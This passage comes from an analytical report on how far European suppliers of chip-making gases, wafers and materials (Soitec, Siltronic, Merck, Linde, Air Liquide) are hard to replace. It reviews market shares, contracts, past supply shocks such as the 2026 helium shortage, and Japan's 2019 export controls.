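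TechInsights reported in *Electronic Gases Market Set to Reach $6.81B in 2026* (2026) that chipmakers use about 21 per cent of the world's helium, and warned that trouble in the Strait of Hormuz could affect Qatar, which has a third of world capacity. The European Union produces very little helium, so Europe mostly has companies that buy, move and store helium from elsewhere. Linde says it has the world's largest and most diverse range of helium sources, on five continents.

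Air Liquide opened a salt cavern for pure helium at Gronau-Epe in Germany in 2016, and Germany could presumably block exports from it. Germany would have much less control over the former US government reserve in Texas, although Messer, a German gas company, bought it in 2024. A German export ban would hurt Asian fabs only if they relied on helium from the cavern, and most can get it more directly from Qatar or the United States.

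Nothing in a fab destroys helium, so a chipmaker could in principle capture and reuse most of it. But the helium that cools the wafers leaks into the chamber and leaves through the pumps, mixed with process gases. Separating it takes equipment that many fabs didn't need while helium was cheap. A fab that recovered half its helium could make its stock last twice as long.

### Neon, krypton and xenon

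Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which print most of a chip's layers, need neon for their lasers. An electric discharge makes argon and fluorine combine briefly into molecules that give off ultraviolet light as they fall apart. Neon transfers energy to the argon and fluorine through collisions. The gas in the laser is 90 to 98 per cent neon, according to *Purer than pure* (2025), a paper on purity in the chip industry. The laser is designed for that mixture, so operators can't simply switch to another gas. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use hydrogen instead, but DUV machines still print many layers of even the most advanced AI accelerators.

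Chipmakers still use an older type of DUV laser, which contains krypton instead of argon, for coarser patterns. Makers of memory chips also add krypton or xenon to some plasmas that etch very deep holes. Argon can replace them in some of those steps, but the etching is usually slower or less even.

All three gases are extracted from air, which contains only tiny amounts of them. *Purer than pure* gives 800 tonnes of oxygen a day as the smallest output at which a plant can profitably extract neon. Plants of that size mostly serve steelworks, which blow the oxygen into their furnaces. The last column of the table shows how much of each gas such a plant could capture in a day if it lost none.

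| Gas | Share of air | Upper limit per day |
|---|---|---|
| Neon | 18 parts per million | 49 cubic metres |
| Krypton | 1.1 parts per million | 3 cubic metres |
| Xenon | 0.09 parts per million | 0.23 cubic metres |

The air that enters the Boise plant contains nearly 600 tonnes of oxygen a day, so even a very large fab's own gas plant is below the threshold. A steep enough rise in neon prices could change that, but the operator would still have to install extra equipment.

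Steelworks plants usually sell a crude mixture, which a specialist refines to the purity laser makers require. Air Liquide's *Long-term contracts, local production* (2026) says the company now purifies krypton and xenon at Cheonan in South Korea for local chipmakers. France could not stop those deliveries at its own border, just as it could not stop nitrogen deliveries in Phoenix. European governments have more control over neon, krypton and xenon from air separation plants in Europe, but steelworks in China and South Korea can also supply these gases.

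Stocks also help much more with these gases than with nitrogen, because the gases keep indefinitely in steel cylinders. Recycling makes the stocks last longer. The laser's electrodes and fluorine slowly contaminate the gas, but the neon is not used up, and SK Hynix said in 2024 that it could recover more than 70 per cent of it. At that rate, three months' normal supply would last about ten months.

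## What market shares, prices and contracts show

A supplier that chipmakers cannot replace should be able to raise prices, ask for payment in advance or dictate other terms. Chipmakers keep their supplier approvals and stocks secret, so the terms they accept are some of the best public evidence of how much they depend on a supplier. Of the five European companies, only Soitec has been getting such terms in 2026. Siltronic got several of them in 2022 but lost most of its pricing power within three years, so Soitec's contracts may not prove lasting leverage.

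### Soitec's reservation contracts

Soitec sells photonics-SOI wafers under capacity reservation agreements, in which customers pay a deposit to secure future output. Chief executive Laurent Rémont described the terms to Vifflin in August 2026, when the company was finalising more than ten of these contracts. Each contract fixes a price and a volume. Customers get their deposit back if they buy the full volume and forfeit it if they buy less. They must negotiate a new price for any extra wafers. They must also tell Soitec how many wafers they have in stock, because some might otherwise over-order to keep wafers from competitors.

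By November, these contracts covered about $1.2 billion of purchases, and most photonics customers had committed through 2028. Soitec doesn't say how much customers will buy each year. If the purchases covered the 27 months from October 2026 to the end of 2028, they would average about $530 million a year, nearly 80 per cent more than the company expects to sell in the year to March 2027.

That year's forecast has risen quickly. In July, Soitec expected photonics-SOI revenue to more than double from just over $100 million. At the end of August, Rémont called $200 million "absolutely a floor", and two days later Soitec (2026) raised the forecast to between 2.5 and 3 times the previous year's figure. In November the forecast rose above $300 million. Revenue from July to September was about $75 million, triple that of a year earlier.

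Customers who sign contracts with Soitec that run until 2028 presumably don't expect anyone else to offer enough wafers before then, and they have probably asked Shin-Etsu Handotai what it could deliver. The contracts therefore give evidence about future supply, whereas the UBS estimate that Soitec has 95 per cent of the market measures only current sales. Shin-Etsu Handotai could in principle expand, but if Soitec stopped supplying, the other suppliers, which have 5 per cent of the market, would have to produce twenty times their current output to replace it.

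The deposits are more ambiguous. Customers pay them because they fear a shortage, but Soitec asks for them because it fears that customers will later cut their orders, as phone-chip makers did. Soitec reported that total revenue fell by 34 per cent in the year to March 2026, mainly because customers were running down stocks. Nearly every smartphone contains chips built on Soitec's wafers, but customers with large stocks could still buy far fewer of them.

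The deposits are also small so far. By the end of September, Soitec had received €86 million (about $100 million), or 8 per cent of the promised purchases, and it will receive more as customers raise production. If losing the deposit is the only penalty, a customer that found another supplier could for now cancel its order at a cost of about eight cents per dollar of wafers it had promised to buy.

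Soitec's profits don't yet suggest that it can charge whatever it wants. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 33 per cent in the six months to September 2026, and the company expects slightly more than 30 per cent for the full year. ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, has a gross margin of a little over 50 per cent. But photonics-SOI brought in only about a third of Soitec's revenue in those six months, and the company doesn't publish a separate margin for it. Photonics wafers could be very profitable while under-used phone-wafer lines pull down the average.

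Other companies in the optical supply chain have signed similar contracts. Semiconductor Today reports that Tower, an Israeli chipmaker with more than 50 active silicon-photonics customers, also has multi-year commitments and is expanding several fabs to meet them. Tower has these commitments even though rivals make the same kind of chip, so long contracts partly reflect a general shortage of optical parts. Soitec's contracts would be weaker evidence of leverage without its market share.

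The stock data could be valuable to a government, because how long customers could keep going without deliveries is normally the hardest of the four tests to check from outside. Soitec should have a good idea of how long its customers could last without its wafers, and France could ask for that estimate.

### The wafer market and Siltronic's place in it

SEMI put world sales of silicon wafers at about $11.5 billion in 2024 and $11.4 billion in 2025. Dividing each company's reported 2024 sales by SEMI's total for that year gives Sumco about 23 per cent of the market, GlobalWafers 17 per cent, SK Siltron 14 per cent and Siltronic 13 per cent. Shin-Etsu Handotai is the largest, but its parent company doesn't report wafer sales separately. Industry estimates usually give it somewhat less than 30 per cent.

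These shares add up to around 95 per cent, well above Siltronic's estimate that the five companies meet roughly 75 per cent of demand. The gap may exist partly because SEMI's total is too low for this purpose. By another estimate, the 2025 market was worth $13.4 billion, which would give the five about 80 per cent.

SOI wafers could account for some of the $2 billion between the two estimates. SEMI's total appears to cover only ordinary wafers, and Soitec alone had revenue of €592 million, or nearly $700 million, in the year to March 2026. The rest may come from Chinese wafer makers, because SEMI relies on manufacturers' figures and may miss some sales by newer companies. Siltronic might also be measuring sales by area rather than value, which would give more weight to makers of cheap wafers.

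Siltronic is about equally replaceable under either estimate. Its 2025 sales of €1.35 billion, or about $1.5 billion, were 13 per cent of the smaller total and 11 per cent of the larger. If it stopped supplying wafers, other producers would have to raise output by 13 to 15 per cent.

The parent company of GlobalWafers owned 13.67 per cent of its competitor Siltronic in mid-2026, according to Siltronic's half-year report. The parent would gain from its shares if Siltronic did well, but it would also gain through GlobalWafers if Siltronic's customers had to buy elsewhere.

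### How Siltronic lost its pricing power

In 2022, Siltronic could sell every wafer it made. Siltronic (2022) reported third-quarter sales of €474 million, full factories and an EBITDA margin of 36 per cent. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, so it leaves out the cost of past investment. For a company that has just built an expensive plant, that makes it a better guide to prices than net profit.

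| Year | Sales | Gross margin | EBITDA margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €1,805 million | 34.1% | 37.2% |
| 2023 | €1,514 million | 24.6% | 28.7% |
| 2024 | €1,413 million | 19.5% | 25.8% |
| 2025 | €1,347 million | 8.3% | 23.5% |
| First half of 2026 | €628 million | −6.4% | 21.4% |

Customers did not find wafers any easier to approve in 2025 than in 2022, and the same five companies dominated the market. But customers had built up large stocks, and wafer makers were opening the plants they had ordered during the shortage. A customer in 2022 would have found Siltronic very hard to replace for a few months, and the same customer in 2025 could probably have managed without it. (A weaker dollar also reduced the later figures, since Siltronic charges for a large part of its sales in dollars.)

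Demand has recovered, but prices mostly have not. World wafer shipments were 13.1 per cent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Siltronic sold significantly more wafer area in the first half of the year, yet its sales fell by 6.9 per cent. Exchange rates explain most of that fall, and without them and the closure of a line for small wafers, sales would have risen slightly. Since the area sold rose by more than that, Siltronic must have earned less per square centimetre, partly because of lower prices and partly because it sold a less profitable mix of products.

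Siltronic (2026) raised its sales forecast for the year slightly on 4 November because of higher volumes. It had also raised the forecast in July, when *Siltronic raises sales outlook as 300 mm wafer demand stays strong* (Ergenay, 2026) quoted analysts at the bank Jefferies who saw signs of prices stabilising. An analyst's note, *Volumen überraschen positiv, Preisgestaltung bleibt das fehlende Puzzleteil* (2026), put third-quarter sales 10.5 per cent above those of the second quarter, which works out at about €355 million, or 18 per cent more than a year before. The year-on-year figure slightly overstates the growth, because Siltronic (2025) had reported that some deliveries slipped from the third quarter of that year into the fourth.

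IT-Times' *Siltronic-Zahlen* (2026) reported another quarterly loss and, in its title, described pricing as the missing piece of the puzzle. Most of the loss comes from depreciation on the new Singapore plant, so wafer prices may still cover day-to-day production costs, but they don't yet cover the cost of the plant. A supplier that customers couldn't do without could probably charge enough to cover both.

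### Prepayments from the last shortage

Siltronic also holds customer prepayments, which totalled €515 million at the end of June 2026, six times the deposits Soitec has received so far. It records them as a debt to its customers, of which only €35 million was due within a year, so most of the money relates to later years.

Customers who prepaid for the Singapore expansion wanted to secure wafers, as Soitec's customers do now. Four years after the peak, the supplier still has those prepayments on its books and is losing money. Deposits are therefore good evidence that customers feared a shortage when they paid, but weak evidence that the supplier remains hard to replace.

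Long-term agreements also make prices a poor guide to current market conditions. Siltronic's prices have been falling mainly on wafers it sells outside these agreements, while customers who signed at higher prices have kept paying them. During a shortage, such agreements protect customers from price rises.

Customers are asking for long-term volumes again, though Siltronic is selective about new contracts while prices stay low. If demand keeps growing and nobody builds new plants, Siltronic could soon collect deposits and raise prices like Soitec, even though its wafers would be no harder to copy than they are now.

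### Merck and the problem of averages

Merck KGaA's electronics business had sales of about €3.8 billion in 2024, out of about €21 billion for the whole group, according to its annual accounts. Roughly €2.6 billion of that came from the semiconductor industry, and most of the rest came from display materials and pigments. SEMI estimated that chipmakers spent $42.9 billion on materials for wafer processing in 2024, which would put Merck's share at 6 to 7 per cent. The true share is a little lower, because Merck's semiconductor sales include the cabinets and pipework that deliver chemicals to machines.

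Merck's record thin-film sales in 2025 are consistent with AI chips needing more layers and more precise films, but a supplier with several approved rivals could grow just as fast in a rising market. Merck's electronics business earned an EBITDA margin, before one-off items, of around a quarter in 2024. That is healthy, but close to what Siltronic earned that year with falling prices.

Company-wide figures cannot show whether a fab depends on Merck for one particular slurry. Suppose a slurry that brings in €10 million a year has no approved substitute, and Merck doubles its price. Merck's semiconductor sales would rise by about 0.4 per cent, too little for anyone reading the accounts to notice. A product that one customer cannot replace is likely to have small sales, so these figures are least informative in the cases that matter most.

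Wacker has the same problem on a larger scale, because its accounts combine chip-grade and solar polysilicon. The polysilicon division's EBITDA margin fell from 20.4 per cent in 2024 to 10.9 per cent in 2025. Judged by that margin alone, Wacker would seem to have little leverage, even though it supplies the silicon for nearly half of all chips.

### Gas contracts that last longer than a generation of chips

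Linde's annual filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission describe contracts for on-site plants as typically lasting 10 to 20 years. They include minimum purchases and clauses that raise the price as costs rise. Air Liquide's annual filings in France describe similar terms for the gases it makes beside fabs, usually for 10 to 15 years. The minimum works through a "take-or-pay" clause. In its simplest form, the customer pays

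payment = price × the larger of (volume used, minimum volume)

If a contract sets a minimum of 40,000 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour and the fab uses only 30,000, the chipmaker still pays for 40,000. The gas company needs this protection because it has built a plant that it can't easily move or use for anyone else. In return, the chipmaker gets a price that follows an agreed formula, often linked to electricity costs and inflation, so the supplier can't simply raise it when the fab becomes busier or more profitable.

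Gas prices under these contracts are almost useless as a sign of dependence, because the parties agree the price while rival bidders are still competing, before the fab depends on the plant. A chipmaker can therefore pay a competitive price for nitrogen and still be completely dependent on its supplier.

Linde's and Air Liquide's accounts don't help much either. In 2024 electronics customers brought in about 9 per cent of both Linde's $33 billion of sales and Air Liquide's €27 billion. Linde's adjusted operating margin that year was 29.5 per cent, very high for an industrial company, but most of its profit came from hospitals, food companies, steelworks and other customers outside the chip industry. Neither company publishes its share of the gas that fabs use.

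Prices of gases delivered in containers, such as helium, can change much faster because chipmakers often buy them on shorter contracts and all buyers compete for the same few sources.

### Cheap supplies that a fab can't do without

Air Liquide planned to invest about $250 million in its gas plant for Micron in Idaho, less than 2 per cent of the roughly $15 billion Micron planned to spend on the fab, but the fab can't run without the gas plant. Soitec's $300 million of photonics-SOI sales are an even smaller fraction, less than a tenth of one per cent, of the hundreds of billions of dollars cloud companies spend on data centres each year.

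In theory, an irreplaceable supplier could charge a customer almost as much as the customer would lose by going without. Suppliers seldom charge that much, and not always because customers have alternatives. Soitec has to sell to the same few companies after 2028, and very high prices would give those companies a reason to pay Shin-Etsu Handotai to expand. By fixing prices for several years, Soitec may give up some profit now but face fewer rivals later. Its moderate margin is therefore compatible with a strong position.

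The force of a government's threat to cut off supply also depends on how much the customer would lose without the product, which has little to do with its price. Commercial evidence is therefore better at identifying suppliers that customers worry about, such as Soitec, than at ruling out the others as sources of leverage. It is fairly convincing evidence against leverage from Siltronic, because customers have openly bought wafers at prices that don't cover the cost of new plants. It leaves the question mostly open for Merck and the gas companies.

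| Supplier | Market share | Sales | Prices and contracts | Sign of being hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soitec, photonics-SOI | 95% by UBS's estimate | Above $300 million expected in the year to March 2027, from just over $100 million | Fixed prices, forfeitable deposits and stock reports, with most customers committed through 2028 | Strong, at least until rivals or new capacity catch up |
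| Siltronic, silicon wafers | 11 to 13% | About €355 million in the third quarter of 2026 | Weak prices and a loss, despite €515 million of prepayments | Weak |
| Merck KGaA, chip materials | 6 to 7% of wafer-processing materials | About €2.6 billion in 2024 | Steady margins, with contract terms mostly undisclosed | Unclear, because averages hide individual products |
| Air Liquide, gases for electronics | Not published | About €2.5 billion in 2024 | 10 to 15 years for on-site supply, with minimum payments | Hidden, because the parties agree prices before the fab depends on the plant |
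| Linde, gases for electronics | Not published | About $3 billion in 2024 | 10 to 20 years for on-site supply, with minimum purchases | Hidden, for the same reason |

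## What happened when supplies failed by accident

In March 2026 the war between Iran, the United States and Israel cut off about a third of the world's helium, which fabs use to cool wafers during etching. Most of that supply was still missing in November, but chipmakers kept their fabs running. They had also got through earlier losses of neon, coolant and quartz that were larger as a share of world supply.

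For chipmakers, the loss of Qatari helium was much like an accident, because Iran attacked Qatar's gas industry without aiming to cut off their supply.

### How the world lost Qatar's helium

Qatar separates helium from natural gas at Ras Laffan, the industrial zone where it also makes liquefied natural gas. It produced about 63 million of the world's roughly 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*). The Iran war began on 28 February. *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (Chan, 2026) reports that drone attacks led Qatar's state gas company to halt production on 2 March. Two days later the company declared force majeure, which releases a supplier from its contracts because of events beyond its control. Further strikes in mid-March did damage that would take years to repair, and the company cut its annual helium exports by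 14 per cent.

The 14 per cent cut was only a small part of the loss. Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, so Qatar couldn't ship helium even from undamaged plants.

The insulated containers that carry liquid helium keep it cold for only 35 to 48 days. About 200 of these containers, which cost around $1 million each, were stuck in the Middle East. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, expected the first months to be the worst, because gas companies had to move containers to other sources before filling them. Containers that had left before the war were still arriving in Asia, which delayed the shortage by a few weeks.

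Asian chipmakers were very exposed, and both South Korea and Taiwan lost their main source of helium. South Korea had bought about 65 per cent of its helium from Qatar in 2025. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88 per cent of its rare-gas imports there, up from 46 per cent four years earlier. Barclays gave lower figures for helium from the Gulf as a whole, 69 per cent for Taiwan in 2024 and 55 per cent for South Korea in 2025, according to Industrial Info Resources' *QatarEnergy Declares Force Majeure on Long-Term LNG Contracts*.

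Nobody outside the chipmakers knew how long their helium stocks would last. One consultant told the New York Times that chipmakers can store about six weeks' worth, while a Taiwanese think-tank director estimated that TSMC had enough for several months. The rating agency Fitch, quoted in *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026), warned that chipmakers might have to reschedule production if the disruption lasted much beyond six weeks.

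The spot price of helium, the price for immediate delivery, doubled within three weeks. But Kornbluth puts spot sales at only about 2 per cent of the market in normal times. Most helium is sold under long-term contracts, so the doubling was a poor guide to what large chipmakers were paying.

### Why the fabs kept running

By late June, more than sixteen weeks after Qatar's helium supply stopped, chipmakers had outlasted the six-week estimate with no sign of trouble. Petroni and Orru reported in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that TSMC expected no significant impact and that the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics had lost no production.

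They quote Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, a supply chain specialist at Moody's, who says chipmakers use about a quarter of all helium and can afford to outbid nearly everyone else for it. The other users are therefore a cushion. If chipmakers take a share *c* of the supply and a fraction *s* of it disappears, everyone else has to cut their use by

*s* / (1 − *c*)

Losing a third of helium supply would leave more than twice what chipmakers need, since they use a quarter of the total. If chipmakers still got their usual amount, other users would have to manage with 44 per cent less. That figure is an upper limit because it leaves out stored helium and extra production elsewhere.

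Chipmakers can outbid other helium buyers because helium makes up only about 0.5 to 1 per cent of their production costs, according to Fitch, so doubling its price would raise those costs by no more than 1 per cent. A welder or a balloon seller would find the same increase much harder to absorb. Gas companies also give chipmakers priority.

Underground storage helped to cover the gap before supply routes changed. Helium gas can be stored indefinitely in a salt cavern, unlike liquid helium in a container. In 2025 Linde opened a cavern in Beaumont, Texas, that can hold more than three billion cubic feet (about 85 million cubic metres). If it had been full, it could have replaced sixteen months of Qatar's output, but Linde had opened it only months before the war and hasn't said how much it held. The American company Air Products said its own cavern in Beaumont allowed it to keep serving customers.

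Recycling probably helped the largest fabs most. Fitch says leading fabs can recycle 80 to 90 per cent of their helium, but the US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026) found that large-volume users in the United States seldom recycled it. Smaller chipmakers may have come closer to a shortage. Polar Semiconductor, which has a fab in Minnesota, buys helium from three suppliers, one of which restricted deliveries, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

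Priority over other users was probably the most important of these protections, because it would have been enough on its own as long as gas companies could get the remaining helium to Asia.

### How Linde and Air Liquide shared out the gas

In a helium shortage, a few gas companies decide who gets supplies. *Iran War Disrupts One-Third of Global Helium Supply*, an analysis by the supply chain software company Exiger, names Linde, Air Liquide, Air Products, Messer and Japan's Iwatani. According to the analysis, these companies protect medical imaging, chipmaking and aerospace first, and make the deepest cuts to balloons, diving and industrial welding.

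Air Liquide's American subsidiary Airgas declared force majeure on helium deliveries on 17 March. MEXC's *US helium distributor calls force majeure after Qatar LNG attack* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that Airgas put healthcare customers first and expected to give some others up to half their usual monthly deliveries. Research laboratories were among the customers at risk. The University of Connecticut told its staff in April that Airgas would review every helium order before processing it, according to UConn's *Helium Shortage* (2026).

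Armelle Levieux, a group vice president at Air Liquide, told an event in Taiwan on 25 March that helium was short and that the company would redirect supplies from other parts of the world (Fine Day Radio, *French Gas Company Reports Helium Shortage Due to Middle East Conflict*, 2026). No public record shows whether helium that American laboratories went without ended up in Asian fabs, but Air Liquide could have sent it there.

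Linde said its many sources largely insulated it from the disruption. It concentrated on existing customers but also used the shortage to seek new multi-year contracts. It raised prices temporarily by 20 per cent from 1 June, according to *Global Helium Shortage*, a University of Washington notice to the university's buyers. Airgas had been adding $13.50 per hundred cubic feet since March, about 40 per cent of the average American base price in 2025, although small customers normally pay more than that base price. Japan's Nippon Sanso announced increases averaging more than 30 per cent from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

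European companies therefore had considerable influence over who got helium, but Europe was short of it too. The EU bought about 40 per cent of its helium from Qatar, and Poland, the EU's only producer, covers about 8 per cent of the bloc's needs. If France had told Air Liquide to supply Asian fabs last, the fabs could have offered higher prices to Linde, Air Products or Iwatani, while European hospitals and factories were competing for the same gas.

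### From June to December

In June, Qatar expected to get its undamaged plants back to full output within a month, a source told Reuters (gCaptain, *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month*, 2026). That recovery didn't happen. Qatar's LNG exports were still severely disrupted in October (Cyprus Mail, *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments*, 2026), and in November Marketplace still put the missing helium at about 30 per cent of world supply.

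By mid-July the United States was the largest supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Asian chipmakers had replaced their main source in about four months, even though Russia had restricted its exports in April and China had temporarily banned its own. They could switch quickly because purified helium is the same whichever gas field it comes from.

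At the end of July, Wang (2026) reported in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that the three countries had avoided broad disruptions to chip production but again relied heavily on one country, now the United States. If the shortage gave anyone leverage, it was the US government.

On 23 October the US Energy Department added helium to its list of critical materials. The listing makes more federal financing available to producers and commits the department to closer monitoring, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026). An assistant energy secretary called helium a possible "single point of failure". According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Energy Department Finalizes Critical Materials List*, the department had previously left helium off because it counted only materials that end up in the finished product.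 Helium cools a chip without becoming part of it. The department added helium even though chipmakers had got through the shortage, which suggests that even a cut-off that stops no fab can lead a government to pay for alternatives.

On 5 December, Qatar's energy minister, Saad al-Kaabi, said the two damaged LNG production lines would return between mid and late 2029 (Varghese, 2026, *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*). If Qatar's helium exports stay 14 per cent lower until then, the world will lose about 9 million cubic metres a year, or 5 per cent of its 2025 supply. The rest of the loss depends mainly on when the strait reopens, after which gas companies could make up the 5 per cent fairly easily.

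### Neon, coolant and quartz

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two Ukrainian neon companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, stopped work. Reuters estimated that they had purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Ingas sold around three-quarters of its output to the chip industry. If chipmakers used three-quarters of neon worldwide and half the supply disappeared, then by the formula above other buyers would have had to cut their use by 200 per cent, which is impossible. Chipmakers therefore couldn't count on outbidding others, and some would have had to go without unless they used less neon, drew on stocks or found new producers.

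Neon prices jumped when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and laser makers responded by designing lasers that used less neon. When prices rose many times over in 2022, several chipmakers had stocks to last weeks or months. The higher prices also gave steelworks and gas companies in China and South Korea a reason to produce more. SK Hynix worked with the steelmaker POSCO and the gas company TEMC, and by October 2022 it was buying about 40 per cent of its neon within South Korea. No large chipmaker reported losing output.

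The shortage of coolant began with an order from a European government. At Zwijndrecht in Belgium, 3M made fluorinated liquids that carry heat away from the wafer holders in etching machines. The liquids belong to the PFAS family of chemicals, and in October 2021 the Flemish authorities barred the plant from emitting any PFAS without specific permission. 3M stopped several production lines. According to Korean press reports, the plant supplied about 80 per cent of the chip industry's coolant of this kind, and chipmakers had enough in stock for one to three months.

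Again, no large chipmaker reported losing output. The liquid circulates in a closed loop, so a fab only has to replace what leaks or evaporates, and a modest stock can last for months. Chipmakers could also buy similar liquids from the Belgian company Solvay, whose speciality chemicals business is now Syensqo. 3M restarted production in stages during 2022. In July that year it agreed to spend €571 million in Flanders, much of it on cleaning up pollution.

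Flanders wanted cleaner air and water and was not targeting chipmakers. But the case shows that a European authority can use environmental law to quickly close a plant that supplies most of the world's chip coolant. The supplier may then leave the market. In December 2022, 3M announced that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025, so customers had to find other suppliers permanently. Lawsuits in the United States contributed more to that decision than the Belgian order did.

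High-purity quartz seemed even harder to replace. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles made from it, because impurities in ordinary quartz would get into the crystal. Two companies mine it at Spruce Pine in North Carolina, and common estimates of their share of world supply range from 70 to 90 per cent. Both companies stopped operating in September 2024, when Hurricane Helene flooded the town and cut its power and roads.

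Sibelco, the larger of the two, restarted after about two weeks, and its competitor, The Quartz Corp, followed within weeks. The storm did little damage to the plants. Quartz sand and finished crucibles keep for years, and wafer makers had enough of both to cover the gap. If the stoppage had lasted longer, chip wafer makers could probably have outbid solar companies, which also use high-purity quartz in their crucibles.

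Both mining companies have European owners. Sibelco is Belgian, and The Quartz Corp belongs to the French company Imerys and a Norwegian partner. Europeans therefore own most of the world's supply of a material that every large wafer maker needs, but the quartz is in North Carolina, where American authorities could keep shipments going.

### Accidents at materials makers

In July 1993 an explosion wrecked a Sumitomo Chemical plant at Niihama in Japan that made about 60 per cent of the world's epoxy resin for chip packages. Traders feared a chip shortage, and spot prices of memory chips jumped. Sumitomo shared out its remaining stock and gave other producers its know-how. They raised their output within months, and chipmakers lost little production.

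A faulty delivery did more damage to TSMC in early 2019 than any of these shortages did to a large chipmaker. A batch of photoresist contained a badly treated ingredient, which left unwanted polymer on the wafers. TSMC scrapped tens of thousands of wafers and estimated that this cut its revenue by about $550 million that quarter, though it expected to recover most of that in the next one. TSMC had approved the supplier, and the photoresist had passed its incoming checks. The accident helps explain why chipmakers are slow to accept new suppliers, even when they are short of material.

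| Case | Share of world supply lost | How long | Stocks | Prices | Chip output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium, 2026 | About a third | Since March 2026 | Six weeks to several months | Spot prices doubled; some suppliers raised prices by 20 to 30 per cent or more | No broad losses reported |
| Neon, 2022 | About half of chip-grade supply | Many months | Weeks to months | Rose many times over | None reported by large chipmakers |
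| 3M coolant, 2021–22 | About 80 per cent, by press reports | Several months | One to three months, by press reports | Not public | None reported by large chipmakers |
| High-purity quartz, 2024 | 70 to 90 per cent | About two weeks at Sibelco | Enough to cover the gap | Little change | None reported |
| Epoxy resin, 1993 | About 60 per cent | Months | Not public | Memory chip prices jumped | Little |
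| TSMC photoresist, 2019 | One bad batch | Weeks | Not relevant | No change | About $550 million of revenue, mostly delayed |

### Why chipmakers outlast most shortages

The damage from a shortage seems to depend less on how much supply is lost than on whether chipmakers can take supply from less urgent users, get the same substance elsewhere, use less of it, or rely on stocks until production recovers. At least two of these options were available in each shortage. The world lost a larger share of its quartz than of its helium, but the quartz loss caused less trouble because the mines restarted within weeks and stocks were large.

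An input's low price helps buyers secure it in a shortage, but it isn't enough. In 2021, car assembly lines stopped for lack of chips that cost a few dollars each. Carmakers couldn't simply outbid other buyers, because chip factories were already full and cars were designed around particular chips made to customers' specifications. That March, a fire at a Japanese fab owned by Renesas, a leading supplier to carmakers, made the shortage worse. The fab took about a month to restart and roughly three to return to its earlier output. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that chip shortages would cut the industry's output by 7.7 million cars that year.

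The record of accidents may also make chipmakers look more resilient than they are. Newspapers cover shortages of helium and neon because whole countries depend on these gases. If a single fab ran out of a custom slurry, the chipmaker and the supplier would both have good reasons not to disclose it.

### Where photonics-SOI would break the pattern

Photonics-SOI is more like the car chips than like helium, because very few companies make it. If UBS is right that Soitec has a 95 per cent share, a fire that stopped all of Soitec's production would leave 5 per cent of the supply, compared with the two-thirds left after the 2026 helium shock.

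Chipmakers also can't bid for more wafers on a commodity market, because customers reserve them under contract and a wafer made for one chipmaker's process may not work in another's. Buyers could still pay Soitec's competitors to expand, but they couldn't bring in a shipload of wafers from another country, as buyers in Taiwan did with American helium.

Photonics-SOI also has few low-priority users to outbid. Helium buyers could take gas from balloon sellers, but most demand for photonics-SOI comes from makers of optical links, and data centres account for much of the growth in that demand. AI companies might outbid makers of telecoms equipment and sensors, who use some of the wafers. Beyond that, they would mostly be outbidding each other, and the total number of optical links would still fall.

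Recycling can't make up much of the shortfall either, because the wafer becomes part of the chip. A fab can reuse neon or top up a closed coolant loop, but it needs a new wafer for every batch of optical chips. Better yields would save some wafers, but not nearly enough to offset the loss of 95 per cent of them.

Photonics-SOI fits the pattern mainly in that customers could stockpile it. Wafers keep much better than liquid helium, so customers could hold as many as they were willing to pay for, if Soitec could make enough for a reserve. If they had six months' worth when Soitec stopped and the remaining suppliers kept delivering, the reserve would last a little over six months. That is less time than Soitec needed to win its first approvals in Singapore, and Shin-Etsu Handotai would have to add far more capacity.

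An accident would probably not stop all of Soitec's plants at once. If a fire closed only the French plants, Soitec would try hard to move production to Singapore. Customers could also use copper and older kinds of optical link for part of their needs.

A slurry that Merck makes for one chipmaker would be an exception to this pattern on a smaller scale, because it has no commodity market or other users and can't be stored for long. Nitrogen is also an exception, even though it is cheap and plentiful, because a fab uses it too fast to rely on stocks.

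## What happened when supplies were cut on purpose

In July 2019 Japan tightened its controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals for making chips and screens. Nobody reported that a fab stopped production. Korean companies soon replaced most of their Japanese hydrogen fluoride, the simplest of the three, but five years later they still bought much of their photoresist, another of the three, from Japan. More recent disputes over gas plants in Russia, helium from China and the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia suggest that a European government that withheld wafers or gases should also expect retaliation, among other effects.

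### Japan's controls on three chemicals

Fabs use hydrogen fluoride to strip glass from wafers. The other two chemicals were photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, a tough, transparent plastic used mainly in folding phone screens.

Japan's government said South Korea had been careless with sensitive goods. Many observers saw the controls as retaliation for South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate people for forced labour during the Second World War. The controls did not ban exports, but from 4 July exporters had to apply for individual licences because bulk licences no longer covered the three chemicals, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Additional restrictions added to METI's licensing policies and procedures*.

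| Chemical | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 | January to May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | 44% |
| Photoresist | 88% | 92% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | 94% |

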